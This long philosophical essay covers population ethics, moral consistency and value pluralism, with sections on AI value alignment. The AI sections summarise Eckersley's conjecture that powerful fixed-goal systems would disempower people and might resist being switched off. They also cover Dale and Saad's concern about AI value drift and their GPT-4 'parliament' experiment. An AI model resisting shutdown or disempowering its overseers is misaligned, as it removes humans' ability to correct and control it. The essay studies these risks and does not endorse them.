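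These explanations weaken the intuition, but some of them also apply to the premises. Anyone who judges that adding 99 million people at a welfare of 1 is an improvement has to imagine a very large number of people and a very poor life, both of which Huemer says we imagine badly. He can answer that he relies on a general principle and doesn't need to picture the case. But people usually find a principle convincing because they have imagined some cases, and those cases probably involved adding a few people with decent lives.

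Parfit moved some way towards Huemer's view. Late in life he wrote that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) quotes this remark. The 29 researchers who signed this joint statement, including Tännsjö, Broome and several economists, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other features matter and may be decisive.

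The signatories neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour. Their reasons for signing differ. Some distrust the intuition, while others think "a life worth living" is too unclear for the conclusion to mean anything definite. Others point out that no real decision involves unlimited numbers of people, so theories that disagree about the repugnant conclusion may agree on every decision we have to make. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest this about climate policy in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, in response to the worry that, if only consistent theories can be justified, the impossibility theorems leave us with no justified theory.

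In an online discussion of the statement, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), several readers agreed with its claims but disliked its form. One saw it as an appeal to authority because it had many famous names and little new argument. Another defended it, saying that the field had grown up around Parfit's aim of avoiding the conclusion and that the name suggests the conclusion must be false. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that the statement takes a substantive position on what a theory must do. It does, but 29 signatures are only weak evidence for that position. The statement does show, though, that specialists who know the arguments well still disagree widely about how much weight to give the intuition against the conclusion.

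### What do other people think?

If the choice depends on which commitments are firmest, it would help to know how firmly people hold each one. In 2022, Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin published a series of survey experiments on population ethics. Reinstein summarises two expert evaluations of their paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research.

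According to the paper, people consider it good to add a happy person to the world, and about as good as adding an equally unhappy person is bad. This supports the benign addition principle. In another study, 157 participants rated the addition of one person with neutral welfare at 4.23 on average, slightly but significantly above the scale's midpoint of 4 (an effect size of 0.35). They may value existence for its own sake, or they may have understood "neutral" differently from the researchers. In the second case, they pictured a life better than the one described, whereas Huemer worries that people picture poor lives as worse than described.

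Participants also tended to favour populations with higher average happiness, even when this led to the sadistic conclusion. So the public seems to share intuitions from both sides of the philosophers' dispute. But when the researchers asked participants to compare two populations with the same total, only 35% recognised that the totals were equal when the people were happy, and only 26% when they were unhappy. Since most participants didn't recognise equal totals, their preferences are weak evidence that they reject the total view.

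The economist Stijn Bruers, who wrote one of the evaluations, rated the paper highly but had only weak confidence in its main result. He expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they can choose from, and to change once they learn that their answers lead to a repugnant or sadistic conclusion. He also questioned the paper's claim that people give suffering more weight than happiness. The researchers had asked what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be good overall, and he thought that asking when a world would be bad might produce the opposite asymmetry. The second evaluator, who was anonymous, doubted that the answers expressed moral views at all, and suggested that some participants may have chosen more or less at random because the questions assumed a kind of arithmetic with happiness that they didn't accept. This evaluator also objected to averaging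 the participants' different views and calling the result what "people believe".

*Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) avoids that last problem by estimating each participant's preferences separately. In 22 scenarios, 115 UK adults divided resources between two groups. How they divided the resources determined how healthy the members of each group would be. In the last 12 scenarios, one group did not yet exist, and participants chose whether to create it. The estimates also allow for participants making mistakes.

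They classify 63.3% of participants as maximising total welfare and 21.5% as maximising the average. Just over half (54.4%) had a critical level above zero, so they would create new people only if those people could be healthy enough. This was true of 94.1% of those who maximised the average but only 38.0% of those who maximised the total. The largest group (39.2%) maximised the total and had a critical level of zero. Nearly everyone (98.7%) was willing to give up some total health to reduce inequality.

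Two in five participants seem to hold the view that leads to the repugnant conclusion, but this is uncertain because zero on the health scale meant the worst health a participant could imagine, which many would consider worse than not living. Participants with a positive critical level on this scale may only hold the common view that some lives are too painful to be worth creating, while those with a critical level of zero may go further than Huemer does. The participants also considered groups of only a few million people and never saw where their choices would lead if the numbers kept growing. Some would probably reconsider if they did, since people who saw a conflict between a principle and their judgment about a case in Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment were more likely to revoke the principle than the judgment.

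### Eckersley's argument about AI

A person can go years without deciding which of their conflicting commitments to give up. An AI system may not have that option if its designers give it a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number and so ranks all outcomes from worst to best. Any such ranking must violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, and a powerful system would act on that ranking. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions. He thinks the argument also applies to bureaucracies that follow rigid rules.

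Eckersley considers four other responses before making his own proposal. Designers could say that present systems make only small-scale decisions, but he thinks the same conflicts already arise in those. They could have the system learn its values from people, but the theorems still apply if it learns a complete ranking. They could look for a better formula for trading off total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering, but he finds that the theorems apply to all such formulas. Or they could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as Huemer does. Eckersley calls this irresponsible while experts are so uncertain and there is no political agreement on which to accept.

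He proposes building the uncertainty into the system's goals, and shows how much of it the theorems require. One of Arrhenius's simpler theorems, which Eckersley uses as an example, involves four populations:

- A contains people with excellent lives. One condition says that some such population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- A+ contains the same people, slightly better off, and a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. A second condition says that this is no worse than A.
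- B is the same size as A+, but everyone has an equal and very low positive welfare. A third condition says that, if A+ has enough badly-off members, B is at least as good.
- Z is the same size as B, and everyone is slightly better off than in B, though their lives are still barely worth living. A fourth condition says that Z is better than B.

So Z is better than B, B is at least as good as A+, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as Z. These comparisons form a circle, so they cannot all be correct.

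One of Eckersley's proposals is a *partial order*, which can leave pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle undecided. If the order leaves open only whether A is at least as good as Z, the other three comparisons still settle that question by implying that Z is better than A.

His other proposal is an *uncertain ordering*, which gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. At least one comparison in the circle must be wrong, so the probabilities of error must add up to at least 1. At least one comparison must therefore have a probability of error of at least 1 divided by the number of comparisons. That is 25% for the circle above and 33% for Huemer's version of the derivation, which has three comparisons. The sixteen-round version has 33 comparisons, counting the judgment that the first population is better than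 the last, so a system could be about 97% sure of every one of them. The long version may be so persuasive because people can spread their doubts over so many steps that no single step seems questionable.

Eckersley suggests that a system with uncertain goals could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask a person. In Marta's office, such software would rank most applicants by need but send her the cases where need, time on the list and family circumstances conflicted. She would still have to decide those cases, and Eckersley admits that none of the ways of handling them is ideal.

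He also conjectures that a more powerful system with a fixed, open-ended goal and no doubt about it will almost always try to disempower people, since they might get in its way. He compares such systems to totalitarian movements, which have often been sure of their moral views. His second conjecture is that a more powerful system with uncertain goals will not try to disempower people unless they are likely to threaten a wide range of the goals it might have. He does not prove either conjecture, and the exception in the second could be large, because a system unsure which of a hundred goals is right would still be unable to pursue most of them if people switched it off.

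## Is a discarded commitment a corrected error or a loss?

We can prove that several commitments conflict without knowing whether the one a person gives up was a mistake. People who think it usually was can point to the history of slavery. An eighteenth-century British merchant could be outraged when North African corsairs enslaved English sailors, and still invest in ships that carried enslaved Africans to the Caribbean. Critics could challenge him to treat the two cases alike or name the difference between them. If he named skin colour or religion, he was relying on a distinction that he would have rejected when the corsairs used it against Englishmen.

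### Like cases alike

*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) explains how *consistency reasoning*, as the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call it, is supposed to work. A person notices that they have judged two cases differently, although the cases are alike in every respect they consider morally relevant. They can put up with the inconsistency or revise whichever judgment is harder to defend. They need no general principle to do this, so consistency reasoning doesn't require their values to be systematic. Kumar and Campbell think the result is progress when people also learn the relevant facts, for example that women do well in high-status jobs or that animals suffer badly in factory farms.

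Peter Singer made a similar claim on a larger scale in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that people who have to justify their conduct to their group need reasons that do more than favour themselves, and that they then struggle to explain why those reasons should apply only within the group. In his account, concern for family and tribe therefore tends to widen to humanity and eventually to animals.

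The campaign against the British slave trade always combined appeals to consistency with other kinds of persuasion. Josiah Wedgwood's medallion of 1787 showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", which challenged viewers to name the difference between him and themselves. Thomas Clarkson collected testimony from sailors, and a printed plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showed the public how tightly traders packed people below deck. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography of 1789 let readers follow one man's life in slavery and feel for him. Rehren and Blunden note that Agnes Tam credits the abolitionists' success to the reasons they gave Britons for redefining British honour, so national pride played a part as well.

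Rehren and Blunden think nobody knows how much moral reasoning contributes to changes like this one. To show that reasoning changed people's minds, historians would need evidence that the same individuals first learned the facts and then revised their moral views. They would also have to rule out other causes of both changes, such as schooling, prosperity or pressure to conform, and show that reasoning linked the two. Nobody kept such records of Georgian Britons. Modern research on prejudice gives some support to sympathy as an explanation. Contact between groups tends to go with less hostility, and it seems to work mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge of the other group.

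Experiments have not settled the matter either. Kumar and Campbell cite order effects like those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, where people rate diverting a trolley more like pushing a man in front of it if they judged the pushing first. They take this as a sign that people are trying to treat the two cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that several other explanations are possible, and that the shift in one of the studies was only half a point on a seven-point scale. Abolition required a larger change, from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust.

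These doubts are about whether reasoning directly changed many people's minds. A few reformers may still have reasoned their way to abolition, and others may have followed because of law, prestige or conformity. Even if most people changed their minds out of sympathy, consistency helps explain why the change was a correction. The merchant's old view conflicted with standards he already held. Sympathy alone doesn't show that a change is a correction, because people can sympathise with anyone, including planters who feared ruin.

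Consistency alone does not determine which judgment to revise, however. The merchant could also have removed the contradiction by no longer caring about the sailors. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, proposes that people keep whichever belief contributes most to the overall coherence of their beliefs. The merchant's horror at the sailors' fate fits with his views about kidnapping, cruelty and breaking up families, so he should give up his tolerance of the slave trade. But Marta's loyalty to her dead friend supports very few of her other beliefs, so under the same rule she would give it up in almost any conflict. In the computer model, she gave it up even though there was no conflict. Abolition is good evidence for removing contradictions, but much weaker evidence for removing a commitment that contradicts nothing and is merely isolated.

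### The money pump

The money pump that Huemer used to defend transitivity also gives people a practical reason to be consistent. Even a rule that looks sensible can produce the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. Suppose Marta has one vacant flat and three applicants, and between any two of them she prefers the one with the stronger claim on at least two of three criteria.

| Applicant | Overcrowding | Time on the list | Poor health |
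|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | strongest claim | second | third |
| Boris | third | strongest claim | second |
| Chen | second | third | strongest claim |

Marta has provisionally given the flat to Ana, and a contractor charges £50 for each change to the paperwork.

1. Boris has a stronger claim than Ana on time and health, so she pays £50 to give him the flat.
2. Chen has a stronger claim than Boris on health and overcrowding, so she pays another £50.
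3. Ana has a stronger claim than Chen on overcrowding and time, so she pays £50 again.

The flat is back with Ana, and the office has £150 less. If Marta goes on like this, the contractor can empty her budget.

The argument shows that acting on circular preferences one choice at a time leaves a person worse off, but not that having several values is a problem. If Marta put overcrowding first and used the other criteria only to break ties, she would still care about all three and nobody could exploit her. In her case, the problem comes from applying a single tidy rule. The argument also does not identify which of the three comparisons is mistaken, since reversing any one of them would break the circle. And she could refuse the third change because she remembers where she started.

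People also refuse to trade away many of their moral commitments. Someone who would not betray a friend for any amount of money will not pay a fee to swap that loyalty for something else. People who merely can't rank two options are a little more likely to lose out through a series of trades. If Marta cannot compare the violin lessons with a donation, she might exchange the lessons and a new bow for the donation, and later exchange the donation for the lessons alone. She would then have lost the bow for nothing. But she can prevent this by keeping track of what she has given up, without deciding which option is better.

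### Can people trust feelings that evolution shaped?

Debunking arguments are attempts to identify the mistaken commitment by looking at where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Debunkers think natural selection resembles the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

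Singer and Joshua Greene aim this argument at emotional intuitions. In the trolley problem, most people approve of diverting the trolley away from five people and towards one, but disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas. Greene traces the emotional response in the dual-process model to an ancient reaction to violence at close quarters, which less personal harm does not trigger. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing became available a million years ago or only two hundred years ago. If they are right, people should discount the intuition against pushing and trust the judgment that it is better to save five.

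*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) rejects three quick arguments for discounting a moral intuition. An intuition is not unreliable just because it is emotional, since emotions may be one way of noticing what matters. To dismiss it as a crude shortcut, we would already have to know the right answers that it misses. And evolution presumably also shaped the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, so an appeal to evolutionary history counts against that judgment as well as the intuition.

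The better version of the argument is that these intuitions respond to how personal a harm is, that this is morally irrelevant, and that the intuitions therefore deserve no weight. Berker doubts that they respond to how personal a harm is. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can turn it to move them to safety, but it will hit and kill a bystander. This harm is personal by Greene's original criteria, yet Kamm thinks causing it is permissible, and Greene has since accepted that the criteria were wrong. Once researchers identify what the intuitions respond to, it may seem morally relevant. Critics of utilitarianism can also say that utilitarian intuitions fail to respond to things that matter, such as the difference between one person's life and another's. Berker's main objection is that the brain scans add nothing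 to the argument, because it rests on the moral judgment that personal harm is no worse than other harm.

Debunking still has a more modest use. People whose verdict depended on whether a man was called Tyrone or Chip, as in Pizarro's experiments, would presumably agree that the name should not matter, so they have reason to distrust their verdict even without a brain scan. Marta, however, thinks it matters whose daughter needs the money, so a debunker who starts from the premise that it doesn't has assumed what she disputes. According to Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, Greene also suggests identifying the areas where automatic intuitions are most likely to mislead, and reasoning more deliberately there. That could count against intuitions about populations of 65 million, which nobody has practice judging, without counting against parents' devotion to their children.

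Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for aligning AI systems with human values. If some human values are evolutionary mistakes, a system that copies human values will copy the mistakes. A capable system might also come across debunking arguments after training and change its values in ways nobody intended. Suppose its designers teach it that people disregard animals because of tribal instincts, and that this disregard deserves no weight. The system might then reject everything else that comes from tribal instincts, including well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Keeping such arguments out of its training data would probably not work for long. The system could find them later, or it could notice the omission and infer that the arguments are good.

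Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little, because mishandling a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while handling one well would not fix a system that was already dangerous. With this caution alone, an eighteenth-century system would have continued to support slavery. They also want human overseers to be able to correct a system's values, and the slavery example suggests that this safeguard matters at least as much as caution.

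### Many values and no master principle

Systematizers tend to distrust a commitment that doesn't fit with any others. Pluralists about value don't see this as a reason for distrust, because they think many separate things are worth caring about. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine goods, that they sometimes conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between fighting for his country and staying with his mother. On Berlin's view, the student, like Agamemnon, loses something of real value whichever he chooses.

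W. D. Ross gave pluralism a more definite form in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends, returning kindness and helping others. Each counts for or against an act, and none derives from the others. When they conflict, people have to judge which matters most in the circumstances. On this view, Marta's fairness at work and her devotion at home could both be basic.

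Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that morality depends on principles at all, a view called *particularism*. He argues that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. The pleasure an act gives someone is usually a point in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. If this is how moral reasons work, anyone who makes all their judgments fit a few principles will get some cases wrong, and the commitments they drop may have been the correct ones.

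Both views have a problem. Ross offers no rule for ranking duties, so people can easily give more weight to whichever duty suits them. Particularism's problem is more serious, because it makes consistency reasoning harder to apply. The merchant could always say that the sailors' situation was different in some way that no principle captures. Dancy can reply that the difference has to really matter, but that will not persuade a merchant who thinks it does. Ordinary morality may also contain real contradictions. Brand Ballard (2003) argues in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium* that, if it does, reflective equilibrium may require more revision than the medical ethicists who use it admit.

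### Is a simpler theory more likely to be true?

Ross wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". A systematizer might reply that symmetry is itself evidence about the facts. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that only moral realists can give this reply. Zhao defines realism more broadly than usual, to include views on which moral truths depend on people's minds, provided they are truths in a demanding sense. Zhao's target is "radical moral theorizing", which gives up many ordinary judgments for the sake of a consistent, simple and deep theory.

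1. Radical theorizing lets a simple, deep theory override ordinary judgments that conflict with it.
2. Anyone who does this needs a reason to value simplicity and depth so highly.
3. The most natural reason is that they make a theory more likely to be true.
4. This reason assumes that there are moral facts for the theory to match, which anti-realists deny.
5. The other reasons available to anti-realists, which appeal to convenience, to morality or to personal preference, do not succeed.
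6. So if realism is false, radical theorizing is probably unjustified.

Zhao uses probability to connect simplicity with truth. As an illustration, suppose we judge ten kinds of act to be wrong, such as injuring people and breaking promises. If pluralism is right, a separate duty makes each one wrong, and if any of those duties might not have existed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, of which only one matches our judgments. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, one of only 20 possibilities matches. Our judgments are then about 51 times as probable on the simple theory. Even someone who first thought pluralism ten times as likely should end up favouring the simple theory by about five to one.

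The result depends on treating all 1,024 combinations as equally likely. Ross thought the basic duties were self-evident, so he would hardly have agreed that injuring people had an even chance of being permissible. If each duty has an 80% chance of holding, all ten have about an 11% chance of holding together, compared with 5% for the simple theory, and the same evidence then favours pluralism.

Actual moral theories also conflict with some of our judgments. How much this matters to a realist depends on how reliable the judgments are. Ross trusted them and stayed close to common sense, whereas Huemer is suspicious of them and accepts large revisions. A realist can therefore revise common-sense morality radically but does not have to.

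Quasi-realists are anti-realists who think moral claims express attitudes but still want to talk of moral truth. Zhao doubts that they can use the argument from probability. The strength of someone's disapproval reflects how wrong they think an act is, not how sure they are. Nicholas Makins has suggested that a person's confidence might consist in a lack of ambivalence. Zhao replies that the argument also needs a degree of confidence in one moral claim *given* another, and that it is unclear how attitudes could supply this.

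Anti-realists could instead favor a simple theory for its convenience, but a simple theory can be harder to use. People make most moral judgments quickly and without effort, while a utilitarian has to predict the consequences of every option. Appealing to convenience also gives Marta no way to work out how much ease of use would make up for losing her loyalty to her friend.

Shelly Kagan gives a moral reason. He rejects "dangling distinctions", which are those that no more general distinction explains. A slaveholder who finds that skin colour accounts for his intuitions has not justified them. Zhao answers that people accept many such distinctions even after reflection, including those between friend and stranger and between drowning someone and letting them drown. Kagan's own theory also relies on an unexplained distinction, between doing the most good and doing less. These replies don't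 help the merchant, because he rejects his own distinction when someone else uses it against Englishmen.

The best anti-realist answer may be Jonathan Bennett's. He pursues general principles because he personally wants to be "whole and interconnected", and does not claim that morality or reality demands it. Zhao objects that moral judgments are also about other people. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, one member should not insist on the cinema. Similarly, a private taste for unity does not justify condemning others for refusing to kill one person to save five.

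This is a good objection to imposing a system on others, but it is weaker when people apply a system to their own lives. Marta could decide that she wants her values to form a whole, although her daughter would bear part of the burden. The objection may also count against ordinary moral blame. If anti-realism is true, unsystematic judgments also express attitudes that some people do not share, yet people blame each other based on those judgments every day. Zhao can point out that most people share these attitudes, but early opponents of slavery were in the minority.

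If Zhao is right, whether Marta's lost loyalty was an error depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, the loyalty's lack of connection to her other values may be some evidence that it was mistaken. Otherwise, that counts against it only if she wants her values to fit together. Zhao still allows for smaller revisions when contradictions become unmanageable or people find that they relied on a distinction they reject.

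### Revising more cautiously

Some methods let people accept a theory without giving up everything that conflicts with it. In reflective equilibrium, a theory fits a judgment by implying it. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, says a theory can also fit a judgment if, by the theory's standards, it is good that the person holds it. Utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person could occasionally be right. But people would live in fear if they and their officials believed this, so by utilitarian standards it can also be good for people to believe that it is never right. Under Eggleston's method, a person can hold both the theory and that conviction.

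Utilitarians benefit most from this method, but others benefit too. One of Kamm's principles about permissible harm is more than 300 words long, and someone who accepted it might think that people would do less wrong if they followed simpler intuitions. Kant's theory probably cannot approve of people following simpler but false intuitions, because it forbids them to cultivate false beliefs in themselves.

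In one version of the computer model, Marta kept her view that a parent may save their own child first, but also accepted a principle that contradicted it. Practical equilibrium would allow this if the principle justified her having that view, but her beliefs would remain inconsistent. Williams's doubts about Hare's two levels apply here too. Eggleston agrees that people tend to resolve contradictions they notice, but denies that anything is wrong with people who don't. The method also leaves open which belief a person should act on when the two conflict. And it would no longer protect Marta's view if she learned that less devoted parents did more good.

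People who are unsure which moral theory is right can divide their confidence among several. Suppose Marta is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident that she has special duties to her daughter. Under a rule called My Favorite Theory, she should follow the more probable theory and stop paying for her daughter's lessons. Dale and Saad object that this ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Marta could instead treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and calculate an expected value. If stopping the lessons gains 10 units according to utilitarianism and loses 30 according to the other theory, the result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so she should keep paying. But the answer depends on how the two theories' units compare, and nobody has a convincing way to compare them. If the loss is only 10 units, the result is +2 and she should stop paying.

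This approach protects a commitment even when the person thinks it is probably mistaken, as long as some theory on the list includes it. Marta's loyalty to her friend would have no influence without a theory of its own. The approach also relies on degrees of moral belief, which some anti-realists may struggle to explain.

Dale and Saad propose a version for AI that avoids comparing units. A "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks would vote and could act only with broad agreement. In their toy example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in duties that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common sense. Testers show them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident. The copies then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget,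 and any one of them can veto the killing. An argument that persuades one member is less likely to persuade all of them. The veto would also block a justified reform, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that their proposal assumes temporary inaction is safer than action.

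## Would having a machine extrapolate human values carry the same danger?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He wanted to avoid building people's present moral errors into the AI. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better, and he warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

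In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. An AI only needs to know where the diamond is to find Fred's volition, but to find Marta's it would have to predict how she would settle the conflict between treating everyone equally and putting her daughter first. In the computer model, a similar process removed two of her commitments.

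### What would the machine extrapolate?

The AI would predict what people would want under four conditions. The first is that they knew more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes. The second is that they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.

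The third condition is that they would be more like the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include killing Steve. The last condition is that people would have "grown up farther together", since people form their values by living with others.

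Telling Fred where the diamond is leaves his goals unchanged, but making him more the person he wished he were changes them by favoring one part of him over another. Almost everyone would favor the part that opposes murder. But Marta may wish she were both fairer and a more devoted mother, and the condition that she become more the person she wished she were does not determine which wish should take priority.

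Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stay within a short distance, and should stop if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he lets the AI go further.

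The word "coherent" in CEV refers to agreement among people rather than consistency within one person. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Two people with inconsistent values could agree that humanity should survive, while a utilitarian and an egoist, each perfectly consistent, might agree on very little. The AI must not force agreement. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity's extrapolated volitions may not cohere at all, in which case the AI should fail visibly and safely.

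Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives emotionally grounded commitments more weight than its name suggests. Yudkowsky objects to giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the AI would disregard everything not on the list. He also doubts that a grand unifying theory of morality exists. In CEV, a wish counts for more if strong emotion or settled philosophy supports it, whereas Rawls excluded judgments that people make when upset.

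Muddled preferences could put people like Marta at a disadvantage, though. Yudkowsky says a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If Marta is torn between fairness and devotion, her wishes could count for less than those of a zealot who has only cared about one thing. Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules, and later in the same text he reclassified them as something that humanity's volition might adopt, not necessarily part of the initial design.

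CEV includes no instruction for the AI to prefer simple moral systems. But the AI would predict what people would conclude after reflecting for a very long time, and those people might systematize their values themselves.

### Seven Armstrongs

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, does not trust even his own extrapolated volition. He imagines a series of selves, each of whom decides what the next will value.

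| Self | What concerns him | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | He wants to care more about other people. | He makes himself more altruistic. |
| Armstrong 2 | He wants to be more altruistic still. | He becomes a perfect utilitarian towards humans and cares more about animals. |
| Armstrong 3 | He wonders why humans should matter more than animals. | He cares equally about all sentient creatures. |
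| Armstrong 4 | Sentience has no clear definition. | He extends his concern to all living things. |
| Armstrong 5 | Viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. | He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. |
| Armstrong 6 | Anything might be beautiful to someone. | He values everything. |
| Armstrong 7 | Animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks. | He tries to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes. |

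Armstrong says only that something like this could happen, and that other versions might end in complete indifference. He doesn't think it counts in favor of Armstrong 7's values that they developed from his own, because under torture he could probably come to accept any values at all. He imagines an opponent objecting that this differs from torture because he would have followed the path willingly. He replies that knowing where the path leads now gives him a reason to change it.

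Most of the seven selves, like the opponents of slavery, find a distinction they cannot justify and stop relying on it. But some of the selves' reasoning is poor. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a blurred line between living and non-living things does not make the difference irrelevant, and that deciding to value everything worthwhile is circular. One added that altruism needs a further basis. If we should care about others because they feel pleasure and pain, our concern should extend to many animals but not to viruses.

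A version of Armstrong who reasoned better should notice these mistakes, so the chain is a poor prediction of what CEV would produce. But better reasoning might not remove the danger. Huemer's argument for the repugnant conclusion contains no such mistakes, and most people still find the result repugnant.

The chain also includes a more ordinary loss that is easy to overlook beside the rocks. Armstrong 3 is a perfect utilitarian towards humans, so his own family matters to him no more than anyone else's. If Marta followed him that far, she would stop paying for the violin lessons, long before she reached the stage of worrying about viruses. Someone who values special attachments will object to this step, while a utilitarian may think it the best in the chain.

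One reader joked about showing the AI the whole sequence as an example of what CEV should not do. In the joke, the AI asks which was the first forbidden step and what general rule prohibits it. The person admits that they aren't smart enough to answer and asks for a little more intelligence. The AI agrees, and asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

Some readers tried to identify the step where the process went wrong. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" sounds admirable but doesn't specify whom to care about or why. In this reader's view, Armstrong 1 was confused from the start, so his next few steps could have been right only by coincidence. Another reader chose the last step because it was the only one that was plainly wrong.

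A third reader denied that Armstrong 1 has any say in the result before he has gone through all the arguments, since his present values might already imply something even more absurd that he hasn't noticed. This reader agreed that the chain goes wrong, but blamed its reasoning rather than its conclusion. Another reader compared Armstrong's objection to that of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to grant black people rights because women might be next.

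A shocking conclusion can be correct, as these readers say. But shock is also evidence that the argument may contain a mistake, and people need to be able to use that evidence while they still feel the shock. If Armstrong may object only after accepting every step, he will by then have become Armstrong 7, who is content and so won't object.

### When many starting points lead to few endpoints

Armstrong's post also led to a proposal to test the whole procedure by checking how many *attractors* it has. An attractor is a state in which a process settles after starting from many different places. If extrapolation has only a few attractors, the outcome depends more on the procedure than on people's initial values.

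Suppose ten trillion possible sets of starting values lead to only a thousand attractors, an average of ten billion sets for each. Singling out one of the ten trillion starting sets takes about 43 yes-or-no questions, while singling out one of a thousand equally likely attractors takes only about ten. The procedure would therefore erase roughly three-quarters of the information that distinguished people's values. Armstrong's side of the discussion took this as a sign of a flawed procedure. A reader asked why, since most searches for a good solution have far more starting points than acceptable answers. Schoolchildren, for example, make many different mistakes in multiplication and end up learning the same tables.

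A small number of endpoints is therefore not enough to condemn the procedure. A more informative test would be to change the procedure and see whether the endpoints change too. If several reasonable methods lead people to the same values, those values may reflect something about human nature or about morality. If each method has its own endpoints, the choice of method largely determines the result, as the choice of weights did in the computer model. Yudkowsky allowed that different initial designs might settle into different end states, each the best by its own criterion, and he did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

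The order in which people meet arguments could matter as well. A hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about strangers, while a hundred stories about cruelty might make them care less. Someone who reads all two hundred might still end up with different values depending on which set came first. If Wei Dai is right about moral simplification, people who adopt the first theory that fits well enough lose the intuitions that would have supported its rivals. Two versions of Marta who met the same arguments in different orders could then disagree about her daughter despite knowing the same things.

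Yudkowsky would count this disagreement as spread, so under CEV the AI should leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. This would protect Marta's commitment quite well, but if extrapolations diverge on most moral questions, the AI will have little to act on. Some defenders of CEV say they would gladly accept an endpoint chosen at random. That is reasonable if people today would love every endpoint, but one endpoint might be a future in which nobody has a special attachment to anyone.

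### Would different people agree?

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues for expecting more agreement than present disputes suggest. A Catholic and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure want very different futures. But if Catholicism is false, as the argument assumes, a Catholic who reflected well enough would stop believing it, and their extrapolated wishes need not conflict. Such reflection could resolve disagreements that depend on factual beliefs. It would help less with a disagreement between Marta and a utilitarian friend, who may agree on every fact about violin lessons and famine relief.

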